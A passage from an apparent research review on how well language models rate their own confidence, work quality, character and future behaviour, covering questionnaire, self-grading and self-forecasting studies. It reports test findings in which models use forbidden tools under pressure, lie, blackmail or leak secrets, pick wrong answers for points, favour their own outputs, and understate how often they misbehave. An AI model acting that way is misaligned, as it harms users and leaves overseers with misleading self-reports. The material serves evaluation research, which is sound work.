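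Effort is also related to errors in reasoning. If each step of a solution has a 95% chance of being right, a three-step solution is entirely right 86% of the time and a 20-step solution only 36% of the time. A model that reports more effort for longer solutions will therefore order its answers fairly well, even if it can't find any mistakes in them. This doesn't work for recalling facts, because a model can produce a wrong date as easily as the right one.

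The results fit this explanation. Effort was most often the best predictor on tasks that needed complex reasoning, while ability and confidence did better on tasks that mainly needed recall. Bhattacharyya and colleagues found that effort kept much of its predictive value after they controlled for the length of the question and answer, and that the competence ratings remained largely useful after they controlled for outside ratings of difficulty. Larger models reported less effort than smaller ones on the same tasks, which suggests that the ratings reflect something about the model as well as the task.

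Asking a model for several ratings helps only if they are combined well. A plain average of all seven was worse than confidence alone, because it gave the uninformative ratings as much weight as the others. A combination fitted to past answers beat confidence alone by 0.11 in AUROC for commercial models and 0.17 for open ones on the hard tasks. Fitting the combination, like recalibration, requires a record of which answers were correct.

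### Judging the quality of its own work

The ratings discussed so far mostly compare different questions or tasks. Recognising which tasks are hard doesn't help a model choose the best of several attempts at the same task. Suvarna and colleagues had Qwen3.5-9B score 32 of its own attempts at each of 100 command-line tasks, then picked the attempt with the highest score. The chosen attempt worked 54% of the time, compared with 42% for a random attempt and 85% for a perfect judge.

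GLM-5.2 scored the same attempts and picked a working one 65% of the time, so having written the attempts gave Qwen no advantage over a more capable model. On one task from the harder set, Qwen rated 31 of its 32 attempts as successes, although only one worked.

The quality of summaries and essays comes in degrees, so researchers usually compare a model's self-ratings of them with grades from people or another model. Self-ratings may be less useful for such work. Bhattacharyya and colleagues found that failures were harder to predict on tasks requiring subjective judgement than on tasks with one correct answer, even when they used the most informative rating for each type of task.

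#### Favouring their own texts

If a model gives its own summaries higher grades than another model's, it may be biased or its summaries may be better. Panickssery and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, therefore defined self-preference as giving one's own texts higher grades when people consider them equally good. When the texts differ in quality, a researcher can subtract the difference that an independent judge finds:

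self-preference = (model's grade for its own texts − its grade for others' texts) − (independent grade for its own texts − independent grade for others' texts).

Kaddour and colleagues report that, on 25 tasks, GPT-5.2-Codex gave its own repairs a 74% chance of being correct and Gemini's a 51% chance. GPT's repairs also worked more often, succeeding on 35% of all 100 tasks compared with 22% for Gemini's. If the 25 tasks were typical, better work accounts for 13 points of the 23-point difference in ratings, and self-preference accounts for the other 10. Gemini gave its own repairs 72% and GPT's 91%. The same calculation gives Gemini a self-preference of −6 points, meaning it rated its own work slightly too low relative to GPT's.

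Both models were far too optimistic about both sets of repairs, so Kaddour and colleagues conclude that self-preference can't be the main reason for their overconfidence.

The subtraction assumes that the model and the human raters use the scale in the same way. Suppose people give model A's summaries 7 out of 10 and model B's 6, while model A gives them 8 and 5. The formula gives a self-preference of 2 points, but model A's scores might be more spread out than people's for all texts. To check, a researcher can have model A grade texts by two other models that people also rated 7 and 6. If it gives those 8 and 5 as well, the 2 points don't reflect self-preference.

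Kaddour and colleagues cite two 2025 studies of models' bias toward their own answers. *Beyond the Surface* (Chen et al.) found that models can prefer their own answer even when it is objectively worse, so better quality can't explain the preference. *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou et al.) found that models also favour texts by other models from the same family, so a model from the same family is a poor choice of independent judge.

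A model that overrates all its writing by the same amount can still rank its own drafts correctly, but it can rank one of them above a better draft by another model.

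## Do models' ratings of their own character match how they behave?

People choosing between models often want to compare their characters. They may want the one that refuses less, adds fewer disclaimers, or stands up to a user who is wrong. Models' answers to questionnaires are easy to collect but have so far been a poor guide. The answers are very consistent, but they barely match what people see in the models' behaviour.

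### How a personality questionnaire works

A personality questionnaire is a list of short statements, called items. Respondents rate their agreement with each item on a Likert scale, usually from 1 to 5. To score a trait, psychologists flip the scores of reverse-worded items, then average all the items for that trait.

Researchers use factor analysis to find groups of items whose answers rise and fall together across respondents. Each group is called a factor, and the researcher names it after its content. The best-known result is the Big Five: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism.

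A questionnaire is reliable if its scores contain little random error. One check is to give it twice and correlate the scores. Another is Cronbach's alpha, which needs only one sitting. If all items vary about equally,

alpha = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r),

where k is the number of items and r is the average correlation between two items. With r at 0.3, ten items give an alpha of 0.81 and forty items give 0.94. Psychologists usually want at least 0.7.

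A questionnaire is valid if it measures the trait it is supposed to measure, and neither of these checks can show that. Suppose a company asks its staff ten questions about punctuality, and everyone answers according to how punctual they would like to be. The ten answers will agree with each other and will be the same next month, so the questionnaire is reliable. But the scores won't show who arrives late, and the company would discover this only by comparing them with arrival times.

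### Questionnaires written for people

Researchers began by giving models questionnaires designed for people. According to *ActTraitBench* (2026), early studies found that post-trained models had personality profiles resembling those of people, and that larger models answered more consistently. More recently, *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) found that a model's repeated answers contain stable clues to its identity, although the model is harder to recognise from its answers in a different language. *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026) also reports fairly stable profiles, but does not compare them with behaviour.

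Studies that compared models' self-ratings with their behavior found little connection. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave 12 post-trained models a Big Five questionnaire and one on self-control, then tested them on tasks adapted from psychology. In one task, the models decided how many cards to turn over in a gamble. In another, they answered a moral dilemma, then saw it again with a user's opposing opinion. Only about 24% of the links between traits and task behavior were statistically significant, and 52% of those went in the direction found in people, compared with 50% expected by chance. Telling the models to be agreeable sharply raised their self-rated agreeableness but had little consistent effect on how often they gave in to the user.

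In *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, Song, Choi and colleagues (2025) ranked ten values and five personality traits within each of eight open models, once from questionnaires and once from the probabilities that the model gave to ready-made replies to real users. Human raters had linked each reply to particular values or traits. Rankings from two different questionnaires about the same values or traits were similar, with average correlations of 0.74 and 0.77. Rankings from questionnaires and reply probabilities correlated at only 0.11 to 0.31. Ready-made replies are an imperfect stand-in for behaviour, because a model might never write them itself. But when people filled in the same questionnaires, their scores predicted which replies they found closest to their own thinking.

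Song and colleagues also found a reason for the models' consistency. Questionnaire items tend to make the trait they measure obvious, so a model can recognise it and give the socially desirable answer each time. When the researchers reworded the items to hide the trait, answers to items about the same trait became less consistent.

The questionnaires may cover the wrong things, so these results don't prove that self-ratings are uninformative. Meyer and colleagues give the example "I like to go to parties", which makes little sense for a system without a body. Models may also differ in ways that no human questionnaire covers, such as how many disclaimers they add. And even in people, the Big Five predict specific behaviour poorly. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports that the correlations rarely exceed about 0.20.

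### A questionnaire written for models

Contreras designed his study to rule out the explanation that human traits don't fit models. He started with 12 kinds of behaviour already known to differ between models, including sycophancy, needless refusals and hedging. For each one, he wrote 20 statements to be rated from 1 to 5, about half of them reverse-worded, and five scenarios in which the model chooses one of four replies. The statements describe observable habits, such as "I provide more context and background than the user explicitly asked for", not feelings. Each of the 25 models, which came from 17 developers, answered all 300 items 30 times.

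Factor analysis of the 240 statements gave five factors, which together used 100 of the statements. Nearly the same factors appeared in both halves of the runs, and they didn't match the Big Five.

To measure behaviour, Contreras wrote 20 everyday requests, four for each factor, and collected five replies to each from every model, for a total of 2,500 replies. Three models (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) judged the replies on all five factors. None of them judged replies from its own developer's models. The 151 people rated a sample of 300 replies, giving a median of 37 ratings per model. The last two columns of the table show how well the models' self-ratings matched the human ratings, before and after a correction explained below.

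| Factor | Meaning of a high score | Items | Alpha | Correlation with human ratings | Corrected correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | Adapts to the user, structures answers, engages | 29 | 0.97 | 0.18 | 0.26 |
| Deference | Stays in scope, withholds judgement | 26 | 0.97 | −0.10 | −0.18 |
| Guardedness | Refuses ambiguous requests, is cautious | 16 | 0.94 | −0.14 | −0.18 |
| Boldness | Is original, confident and opinionated | 10 | 0.93 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
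| Verbosity | Adds disclaimers, preambles and offers | 19 | 0.94 | 0.40 | 0.71 |

The average correlation with human ratings is 0.09, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.18. The questionnaire is highly reliable, but it has little or no demonstrated validity on four of the five factors.

Some models' self-ratings were far from people's ratings of them. Claude Opus 4.6 rated itself about two standard deviations less guarded than the average model, but people rated it slightly more guarded than average. Llama 4 Maverick rated itself close to average, but people rated it almost two standard deviations above average. Every model rated itself below 2 out of 5 on deference, so ranking the models by these self-ratings shows only how firmly each one rejected the description.

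Verbosity is the partial exception, but self-rated verbosity doesn't seem to measure length, since its correlation with the number of words a model wrote was only 0.12. It may instead reflect how padded a reply seems to a reader. The verbosity scale also kept few reverse-worded items, so a tendency to choose high or low numbers could affect it more than the other scales.

The scenarios covered the same 12 kinds of behaviour as the statements, but the models' rankings in the two formats were unrelated, with an average correlation of −0.07. Someone choosing a model based on its self-description could therefore choose a different one just by changing the format of the questions.

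### Noisy ratings and few models

The human ratings contain random error too, which lowers any correlation with them. To estimate how much, Contreras repeatedly split each model's ratings into two random halves and checked how well the halves agreed across models. After an adjustment for the smaller size of the halves, this gave reliabilities between 0.31 for deference and verbosity and 0.62 for guardedness. He then used a formula that Charles Spearman published in 1904:

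corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of self-ratings × reliability of human ratings).

The noise ceiling is the square root of the human ratings' reliability, and dividing a correlation by it corrects for noise in those ratings. For verbosity the ceiling is 0.56, so the correlation rises from 0.40 to 0.71. For guardedness it is 0.78, so the correlation only changes from −0.14 to −0.18. Noise in the human ratings can't explain the failure on guardedness, where the ratings are the most reliable. The corrected figure for verbosity is uncertain because it depends on an estimated reliability of 0.31. If the true reliability were 0.5, the corrected correlation would be 0.57.

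The small number of models is a bigger limitation. Before correction, the confidence interval for verbosity runs from −0.18 to 0.70, so even that exception isn't certain. Contreras calculates that confirming a true correlation of 0.40 would take about 50 models. His 25 models also provide less evidence than 25 independent ones would, because several come from the same developer and share training data and methods. When he repeated the factor analysis without OpenAI's four models, the verbosity factor changed considerably. The average over all five factors is more precise, and its interval rules out a moderate match.

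The choice of requests could also affect the result, because the human ratings cover replies to all 20 requests and most give a model little reason to be guarded. On the four requests written to test guardedness, the correlation with self-ratings was 0.35, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.62. With so few requests, this only hints that models might describe their caution better than the main result suggests.

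### Checking self-ratings with model judges

On average, self-ratings correlated only slightly better with the model judges' ratings (0.13) than with people's (0.09). For responsiveness, however, the correlation was 0.53 with the judges but only 0.18 with people, even though judges and people agreed fairly well (0.59). A developer who checked the responsiveness scale only against model judges would have concluded that it was valid.

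One possible explanation is that the judges and the self-ratings share something that people don't, perhaps a learned idea of what a helpful assistant sounds like. Contreras tested this by checking whether a single quality could account for all three sets of scores. Suppose it drives self-ratings with strength a, judges' scores with strength b and people's scores with strength c, each between 0 and 1. The correlations are then ab between self-ratings and judges, bc between judges and people, and ac between self-ratings and people. Multiplying the first two gives b² × ac, which can't be larger than ac. The correlation between self-ratings and people should therefore be at least 0.53 × 0.59, or about 0.31, but it was 0.18.

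With 25 models, the shortfall could be due to chance. A direct test of whether 0.53 is larger than 0.18 gave a p-value of 0.04, but only for this one factor. If there were no real differences, five such tests would produce at least one result below 0.05 about 23% of the time. An earlier version of the analysis had ruled out a single shared quality, but the result weakened after Contreras corrected a scoring error. He now calls the pattern "suggestive, not established".

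Two findings do support it. The gap remained when he controlled for the length, formatting and exclamation marks of the replies. Noise in the human ratings also probably isn't the whole explanation, because correcting for it raises the figure only from 0.18 to 0.26. On verbosity, the judges clearly used a different standard from people, since their ratings had a correlation of 0.87 with word count, compared with 0.44 for the human ratings.

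### How post-training shapes self-descriptions

Contreras suspects that post-training teaches models to describe themselves as helpful assistants without making their behaviour match. In *The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report*, Plisiecki, Chmielewski and colleagues (2026) propose a more detailed theory, in which post-training works through two processes. Persona installation teaches the model to describe itself as warm, absorbed and finding meaning in things. Attribution gating suppresses first-person claims to distress, loss of control, personal flaws or risky ambitions, although the model can still make such claims when it plays a human.

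The theory grew out of earlier work in which 50 models answered 45 questionnaires written for humans. The models differed mainly in how far they presented themselves as having experiences, a dimension the researchers called the Pinocchio Axis. Plisiecki and colleagues split this axis into two 24-item scales, a warm scale with items like "even little things can make me happy" and a distress scale with items like "my emotions get out of control".

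They first checked whether the scales depend on particular sentences. They gave 41 of the original models three versions of the questionnaire, with original, paraphrased and newly written items. Scores on the same scale had an average correlation of 0.84 across versions, compared with 0.27 between the two scales. The original items also gave nearly the same scores as they had eight months earlier, with a correlation of 0.93.

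The main test used 206 open models, including 67 pairs of a base model (pretraining only) and its post-trained version. Post-training raised the warm score, on a scale from 0 to 1, in 62 of the 67 pairs, by 0.20 on average. The average change was positive for each of the 11 organisations that made the models.

Post-training had a less uniform effect on the distress score, which hardly changed on average (+0.04) but moved by up to about 0.4 in either direction in individual pairs of base and post-trained models. Size barely correlated with the distress score among base models (0.11), but larger post-trained models tended to claim less distress (a correlation of −0.42). The clearest reduction was in Qwen3.5-35B, whose score fell from 0.47 to 0.08 after post-training.

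The evidence for suppression comes from asking models to answer again as a typical person. In the group of 41 models, the quarter with the lowest distress scores endorsed distress items at 0.19 for themselves but 0.47 for the person. The highest quarter endorsed them at 0.54 for themselves and 0.58 for the person. The low scorers could therefore produce claims of distress but didn't apply them to themselves. This doesn't quite prove suppression, because a model that has no distress should also rate itself lower than a person. Post-training may have taught these models to answer as an AI system instead of continuing the text as a human respondent would.

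The evidence for persona installation is stronger, but it also has a weakness. Base models can't hold a chat, so the researchers gave them plain text and allowed only numbers as answers, while post-trained models answered in a normal chat. Some of the rise in warmth could come from this difference in format. The link between size and gating doesn't have this problem, because it holds within the post-trained models. However, the researchers hadn't predicted that link and say it needs to be confirmed on new models.

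Plisiecki and colleagues limit the theory to how models present themselves, and they did not measure behaviour. The theory also can't directly explain Contreras's results, because his statements avoid feelings. He offers a similar explanation for guardedness, that models learn to call themselves careful whether or not they are. But average self-ratings on the guardedness scale ranged from 2.77 to 4.67, so if models do learn this, some learn it much more thoroughly than others.

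### Belief in their own abilities

Jackson, Jensen and colleagues (2025), in *Simulated Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, tested self-efficacy, which is a person's belief in their ability to cope with difficulties. This trait is easier to check, and the researchers compared it with how well models did on tasks. Ten models filled in a standard ten-item human scale with statements such as "I can solve most problems if I invest the necessary effort". Each item scores 1 to 4, so totals run from 10 to 40. The models filled in the scale once without a task, once after three maths questions, once after three common-sense questions and once after three summaries.

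The answers were again reliable. When the researchers gave each questionnaire three times, with the items in different orders, 95% of the ratings were identical every time. Alpha was between 0.79 and 0.92. But some models' totals changed greatly from one task to another:

| Model | No task | After maths | After common sense | After summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 31 | 31 | 31 | 31 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
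| Qwen3-30B | 10 | 30 | 26 | 27 |
| Qwen3-4B | 29 | 19 | 31 | 17 |

All ten models got every maths and common-sense question right, so the differences in their self-efficacy totals after those tasks didn't reflect performance. Only the summaries varied in quality. Grok 4, which rated itself highest overall, missed key details in two of its three summaries, while Jackson and colleagues count Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the lowest self-raters, among the accurate models. The study gives no sign that self-efficacy tracks ability, but it can't rule that out, because three summaries per model are far too few to rank ten models.

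The models' explanations suggest that much of the difference between Qwen3-30B's and GPT-5's totals comes from how readily each model applies human words to itself. With no task, Qwen3-30B gave itself the lowest possible rating on every item, and its explanation was that concepts like effort didn't apply to it. GPT-5's explanation treated effort as its capacity to process and solve problems, and its total was 27.

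### Narrower questions

Questions about one specific behaviour may predict behaviour better than questions about broad traits. Kocielnik and colleagues compared Big Five items with items such as "When making risky decisions in this card game, I intend to flip cards carefully". In people, such intentions correlate with behaviour at about 0.47.

The researchers tested 11 models on four tasks. They ran each model about 54 times, changing the temperature, instructions and version of the questions, and checked whether its ratings and behaviour varied together. The results therefore describe changes within each model and don't show which model is the most cautious or honest. The table shows average correlations for the narrow questions, with and without the model's questionnaire answers visible to it during the task.

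| Behaviour | Same conversation | Separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty about its own confidence | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Giving in to a user's opinion | 0.47 | −0.07 |
| Taking risks in a card game | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Avoiding stereotyped associations | −0.59 | −0.66 |

Big Five items correlated at most 0.07 with the first three behaviours, even within the same conversation. Answers to the narrow questions predicted stereotyping, but in the wrong direction. Models made more stereotyped associations in the runs where they expressed a stronger intention to avoid them.

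The result for giving in to users shows how a questionnaire can itself create a match between models' ratings and their behaviour. The models' ratings were fairly similar in matching runs of the two set-ups (a correlation of 0.59), but their behaviour was not (−0.02). Kocielnik and colleagues conclude that the questionnaire influenced the behaviour when it was in view. Across all four tasks, only Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B kept a clearly positive match in separate conversations. Safety evaluators need this kind of match because, in ordinary use, a model's context doesn't include its earlier questionnaire answers.

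## Can a model say how often it will do something, and is the answer about itself?

Asking a model how often it does something avoids having to decide what a 4 on a questionnaire means. Researchers put the model in many situations, count how often it does the thing in each one, ask it to predict those rates, and compare its predictions with the counts.

When a model correctly estimates how often it will do something, the estimate may be based on information about its own habits, or on general knowledge of how AI systems behave, if the model is a typical one. So far, models without special training predict their own behaviour poorly, and most of what they get right seems to come from general knowledge.

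### Predicting answers to single prompts

In the coding example from the first section, Zeng and colleagues compared Claude Opus 4.7's estimate of how often its code would call a built-in function (0.92) with the measured rate (0.20). The model expected to use `max()`, the usual choice for such a problem, but four of its five solutions compared the numbers by hand. Its score was

1 − (0.92 − 0.20)² = 1 − 0.72² = 0.48.

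This scoring method is lenient. A model that answered 0.5 to every such question would have scored 0.91 here and could never score below 0.75.

The full benchmark has nine tasks, and four of them ask for a number:

| Form of the answer | What the model has to predict or propose |
|---|---|
| Number from 0 to 1 | How likely an edit to the prompt is to change its answer; how likely it is to answer correctly; what confidence it stated earlier; how often some feature will appear in its output |
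| Yes or no | Whether an edit will change its answer |
| One of three options | Which of three edits is most likely to change its answer; which part of the prompt affects its answer most |
| Free text | Its full output; an edit that would change its answer |

A tenth task, for open models only, asks about the probabilities a model gives to its answer choices.

Six leading models averaged raw scores between 0.76 and 0.92 on five of the nine tasks, but a constant guess often does well too. The multiple-choice tasks also count any choice as correct if none of the three edits changes the model's answer, because the options then tie.

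Zeng and colleagues therefore ranked 18 models by skill, the gain over a dummy predictor. DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest average, at only +0.147. Even that overstates its self-knowledge, because the dummy's score is set to zero on the two free-text tasks, which account for much of the average. More capable models didn't consistently do better.

A model can predict a sensible response and then fail to give it. In a simple maths problem, Grace weighs 125 pounds and Alex weighs 2 pounds less than four times that, so Alex weighs 498 pounds and together they weigh 623. The researchers added a remark that "in this dataset" Alex's recorded weight is 497 pounds. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 all predicted that they would ignore the remark. Claude mostly did, but GPT-5.5 answered 622 in nine of ten trials and Gemini in all ten. Their predictions described what a careful solver would do,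 much as Claude's prediction about `max()` described what most programmers would do.

### Taking the model out of the question

Blandfort and Pawar tested directly whether a model's predictions of how often it will do something contain information about that model in particular. They measured nine kinds of behaviour, including whether a model breaks an airline's rules for an insistent customer and whether it picks an exam answer it believes is wrong to earn more points. They count twelve models because they ran three of their nine, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, both with and without reasoning.

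The researchers compared fifteen ways of predicting the rates. Four give only a description of the situation, three use a record of the model's behaviour in other situations, four show the exact test items, two observe the model in newly written scenarios, and two never consult the model. The researchers used one set of situations to choose the wording of the questions, wrote down what they expected to find, and then scored a second set once. Of their 13 expectations, nine held, one held partly and three failed.

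The direct question is how many times out of 100 such situations the model would, for example, change its answer. When the model sees the exact items, it predicts its response to each of up to 20 items, and the average is its predicted rate. The generic-agent control is the same question about capable AI agents in general. The table shows how well each method ordered the situations, as an average correlation with the measured rates.

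| Behaviour | Self, description only | Self, exact items | AI agents in general, exact items | Other models' answers about themselves, exact items | Other models' measured behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treats demographic groups differently | −0.11 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| Uses a forbidden tool under pressure | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.43 | 0.28 | 0.46 |
| Answers exam questions correctly | 0.06 | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.62 | 0.83 |
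| Drops a correct answer under pushback | 0.03 | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.67 |
| Picks a wrong answer for points | 0.02 | 0.29 | 0.38 | 0.53 | 0.89 |
| Breaks airline rules | 0.01 | 0.11 | −0.09 | 0.24 | −0.09 |
| Hands an airline customer to a human | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.02 | 0.21 | 0.38 |
| Lies under pressure | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.37 | 0.17 | 0.73 |
| Blackmails, leaks secrets or lets someone die | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.30 |
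| **Average** | **0.04** | **0.24** | **0.28** | **0.35** | **0.53** |

A model's forecast of its own behaviour is almost useless when the model sees only a description. Seeing the items helps, but asking the model about AI agents in general works just as well as asking about itself. The difference between the two is −0.03 (confidence interval −0.10 to +0.03), so asking about the model itself has at most a small advantage.

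The 0.35 for other models' answers comes from averaging several models' forecasts. An average usually beats a single forecast because individual errors partly cancel, so the 0.35 doesn't prove that each of the other models predicts this one better than it predicts itself.

The generic-agent control is also open to an objection, because a model might answer a question about "AI agents" by predicting what it would do itself. The question about itself and the question about agents would then draw on the same self-knowledge and score equally well. Blandfort and Pawar checked this by comparing each model's answers with every model's behaviour. Answers based on self-knowledge should match the model's own behaviour clearly better than that of other models. The correlation was 0.27 with its own behaviour and 0.25 with the behaviour of others.

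Giving a model its own track record raised the correlation from 0.04 to 0.19, but Claude Sonnet 4, acting as an outside analyst, reached 0.28 with the same records. In a further test, models predicted no better from their own records than from other models' (0.24 and 0.25), so the useful information was in the records and any capable reader could use it.

#### Which of two situations?

When models see only a description of the situations, asking them to choose the one in which they are more likely to do something works much better than asking for a rate (the average correlations were 0.22 and 0.04). The gain was clear for forbidden tools. When asked for rates, models answered that they would never use one, so their answers didn't rank the situations. A forced choice doesn't require a model to give a rate. When models saw the exact items, the advantage disappeared (0.22 for choices and 0.24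 for rates). The study didn't ask the paired question about a generic agent, so it can't show how much of the 0.22 is about the model itself.

Researchers can also observe what a model does instead of asking it. Blandfort and Pawar had another model write new scenarios from the same descriptions, then counted what the tested model did in them. This takes far more resources than asking and reached only 0.14 on average, but for blackmail, leaks and letting someone die it reached 0.56, better than any other method. Invented scenarios evidently recreate only some kinds of pressure.

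### How much is there to know about one model?

A model can't show self-knowledge if it behaves just like all the others. To estimate how much there is to know about one model in particular, Blandfort and Pawar compute

model-specific share = 1 − (correlation with other models' average behaviour / noise ceiling)².

Suppose a model's rates correlate at 0.6 with the other models' average, and the noise ceiling (the highest correlation that noisy measurements allow) is 0.9. Dividing 0.6 by 0.9 gives 0.67. Squaring that gives 0.44, the share of the reliable variation that the other models' behaviour accounts for. The remaining 0.56 is specific to this model.

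The share is about 0.04 for exam questions because models find the same subjects hard. Someone who knew only which subjects are hard could rank them almost perfectly for any model, and even complete self-knowledge would barely improve the ranking. So a tie with the generic-agent control means little on exam questions. The share is about 0.97 for breaking airline rules. Other models' behaviour doesn't help predict a model's own in that test, so self-knowledge would be easy to detect.

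It didn't, with a correlation of only 0.11 even when the model saw the items. For both airline behaviours, the question about the model itself beat the generic one by 0.20. This is weak evidence of self-knowledge, because other models' answers about themselves did about as well or better, and each model had only seven situations to rank. The model also saw only the opening of a long conversation, so it may have failed because nobody could foresee how the conversation would go.

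Demographic bias is a cleaner test because the model-specific share is high, about 0.76, and the model sees everything that affects its decision. The questions about itself and about AI agents in general tied at 0.26. But the test also provides some of the study's best evidence for self-knowledge. A model's own forecasts still had a correlation of 0.15 (interval 0.05 to 0.26) with its behaviour after the researchers accounted for other models' behaviour. That could be a trace of self-knowledge, or reading the items could reveal something general that the other models' average misses.

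The shares are rough because they depend on which models are compared and on the estimated noise ceilings. They are also upper limits on what a model could report, since a habit can be stable and peculiar to one model even if that model has no access to information about it.

### The flattering shift

Asking about "you" does change the size of the answers. On the six harmful behaviours, models' forecasts from a description were 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. When models saw the exact items, the gap was 9 points. They forecast higher exam accuracy for themselves than for other agents, by 7 points from a description, so they don't simply give lower numbers whenever a question is about them. Blandfort and Pawar added this comparison after seeing the test results, but the intervals for both harmful-behaviour gaps are well away from zero.

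The understatement was largest for using forbidden tools, where forecasts from a description were on average 42 percentage points too low. More detail sometimes increased the understatement. One small Gemini model predicted that it would pick a wrong answer to earn points 75% of the time on average, but its prediction dropped to zero when the question spelled out that the answer would be wrong.

When researchers ask how often a model will do something, its answer may reflect a policy instead of a predicted frequency. "I would not do that" is a reasonable reply to a question about principles, but it is a poor forecast if the model sometimes does it. In a test of different wordings with the six smaller models, 72% of answers about "you" were exactly zero, compared with 49% of answers about a generic agent.

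If models were hiding their true rates, a less direct question might reveal them. Blandfort and Pawar borrowed a method that survey researchers use for sensitive topics. They showed the model a list of behaviours and asked only how many it would do, then repeated the question with the sensitive behaviour added. The difference between the two counts gives a rate for that behaviour without the model having to state it directly. On four of the tests, these rates had an average correlation of 0.00 with actual behaviour. A few other ways of disguising the question helped with a single model but not with the rest. Concealment therefore seems unlikely to be the main problem, although these experiments can't fully separate it from a lack of self-knowledge.

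Asking about a generic agent removes most of the average understatement, but not the typical error:

| Question | Average bias | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| Self, description only | −0.19 | 0.25 |
| AI agents in general, description only | −0.07 | 0.27 |
| Self, exact items | −0.09 | 0.23 |
| AI agents in general, exact items | −0.02 | 0.24 |

The generic question, which asks about AI agents in general, produces more overstatements, and these offset the understatements in the average. For picking wrong answers to earn points, models' forecasts from a description were only 2 percentage points too low when the question was about themselves, but 31 too high with the generic question. Blandfort and Pawar recommend the generic question with exact items where nobody can measure the behaviour directly. That makes sense for an evaluator who mainly worries about false reassurance, but it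 won't make individual forecasts more accurate.

### Do larger models know themselves better?

The leading models in the study predicted their own behaviour from a description about as badly as the smaller ones. The difference in correlation was +0.02, with an interval from −0.12 to +0.17, so the study can't rule out a modest advantage for the leading models. When the models were shown the exact items, the correlations were 0.36 for leading models and 0.32 for smaller ones. The comparison covers only four of the nine tests, because some leading models never misbehaved in the longer tests, so there was nothing to rank.

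Across all twelve set-ups, those with higher exam accuracy tended to forecast better from a description (a correlation of 0.48), but with so few set-ups this could easily be chance. This tendency did not appear when the models saw the items.

When the items were shown, reasoning before answering improved the forecasts of two of the three leading models. It improved their answers about AI agents in general even more, so it probably made them better at predicting how the items would affect any model.

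### Evidence that models do know something about themselves

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) found a clear advantage for self-prediction, but only after training. They asked models about a property of a single answer, such as its second letter or whether it would be an even number. Before training, models did about as well as always guessing the most common answer. The researchers then fine-tuned each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour and, for comparison, fine-tuned a second model on the first model's behaviour. All the models had to answer without reasoning in writing first.

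On new kinds of prompts, Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own answers correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, generally the more capable model, predicted Llama's correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o predicted its own answers correctly 49.4% of the time, and Llama predicted GPT-4o's 36.6% of the time. Since each model predicted itself better than the other model did, greater ability can't explain the advantage. More training examples didn't close the gap.

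Calibration improved as well. If a model asked to name an animal says "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%, it should predict a 70% chance that the second letter will be "a". On a task like this, training Llama on its own behaviour cut its average error from 23.0 points to 8.7, while training it to predict another model cut the error only to 21.3. The training examples contained only each model's most likely answer, so they didn't teach these probabilities directly.

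Binder and colleagues also changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The training included no questions about GPT-4o itself. Where its behaviour had changed, GPT-4o's predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time. If it had only memorised facts about itself, it should have kept predicting the old behaviour.

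*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) raises two doubts. Because the models needed training, it remains unclear whether ordinary models can introspect at all, and a fair comparison should account for how similar two models already are. On their own tasks, Zeng and colleagues found no consistent advantage for self-prediction after training. Qwen could predict Llama's behaviour better than Llama could, although one other pair of models did show an advantage.

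These findings conflict less with those of Blandfort and Pawar than the papers' titles suggest. Binder and colleagues think a model may work out its answer internally and then read off that answer's second letter. That is possible for a short answer to one prompt. The models failed to predict features of longer outputs, such as the main character of a story they would write, presumably because they couldn't work out the whole output in a single step. A rate across many situations may not be present inside the network at any one moment, in which case the model couldn't read it off.

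This explanation doesn't cover everything, because the forecasts with exact items in view also concerned one prompt at a time. But those models had no special training, and the untrained models in *Looking Inward* did poorly too. Where the two studies overlap most closely, they agree. Llama predicted whether it would change its answer after "Are you sure?" with 74.5% accuracy, but GPT-4o, trained on Llama's behaviour, managed 76.5%. (A later section covers what such training does for forecasts of rates.)

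#### When stated preferences predict behaviour

In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) asked five leading models for preferences instead of forecasts. For every pair from a list of 72 possible donation recipients, each model said which one it preferred. The researchers used these choices to rank the recipients for each model, then looked for effects of the ranking in separate conversations. All five models also ranked half of the list directly, and these rankings agreed closely with the ones based on pairs (correlations of 0.91 to 0.92).

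| Behaviour | Link with the model's stated preferences |
|---|---|
| Advising a user which recipient to choose | Very strong in all five models (rank correlations of 0.94 to 0.98) |
| Refusing to give such advice | More refusals for less-preferred recipients in all five (0.57 to 0.83) |
| Answering reading questions to win a donation for the recipient | Slightly more accurate for preferred recipients in two models, less accurate in one, no clear effect in two |
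| Web research and hacking tasks for the recipient's benefit | No effect found |

Even in the model with the strongest effect on reading questions, accuracy differed by less than one percentage point between the most and least preferred recipients. The test of longer tasks compared only ten recipients per model, so it could have missed an effect of that size.

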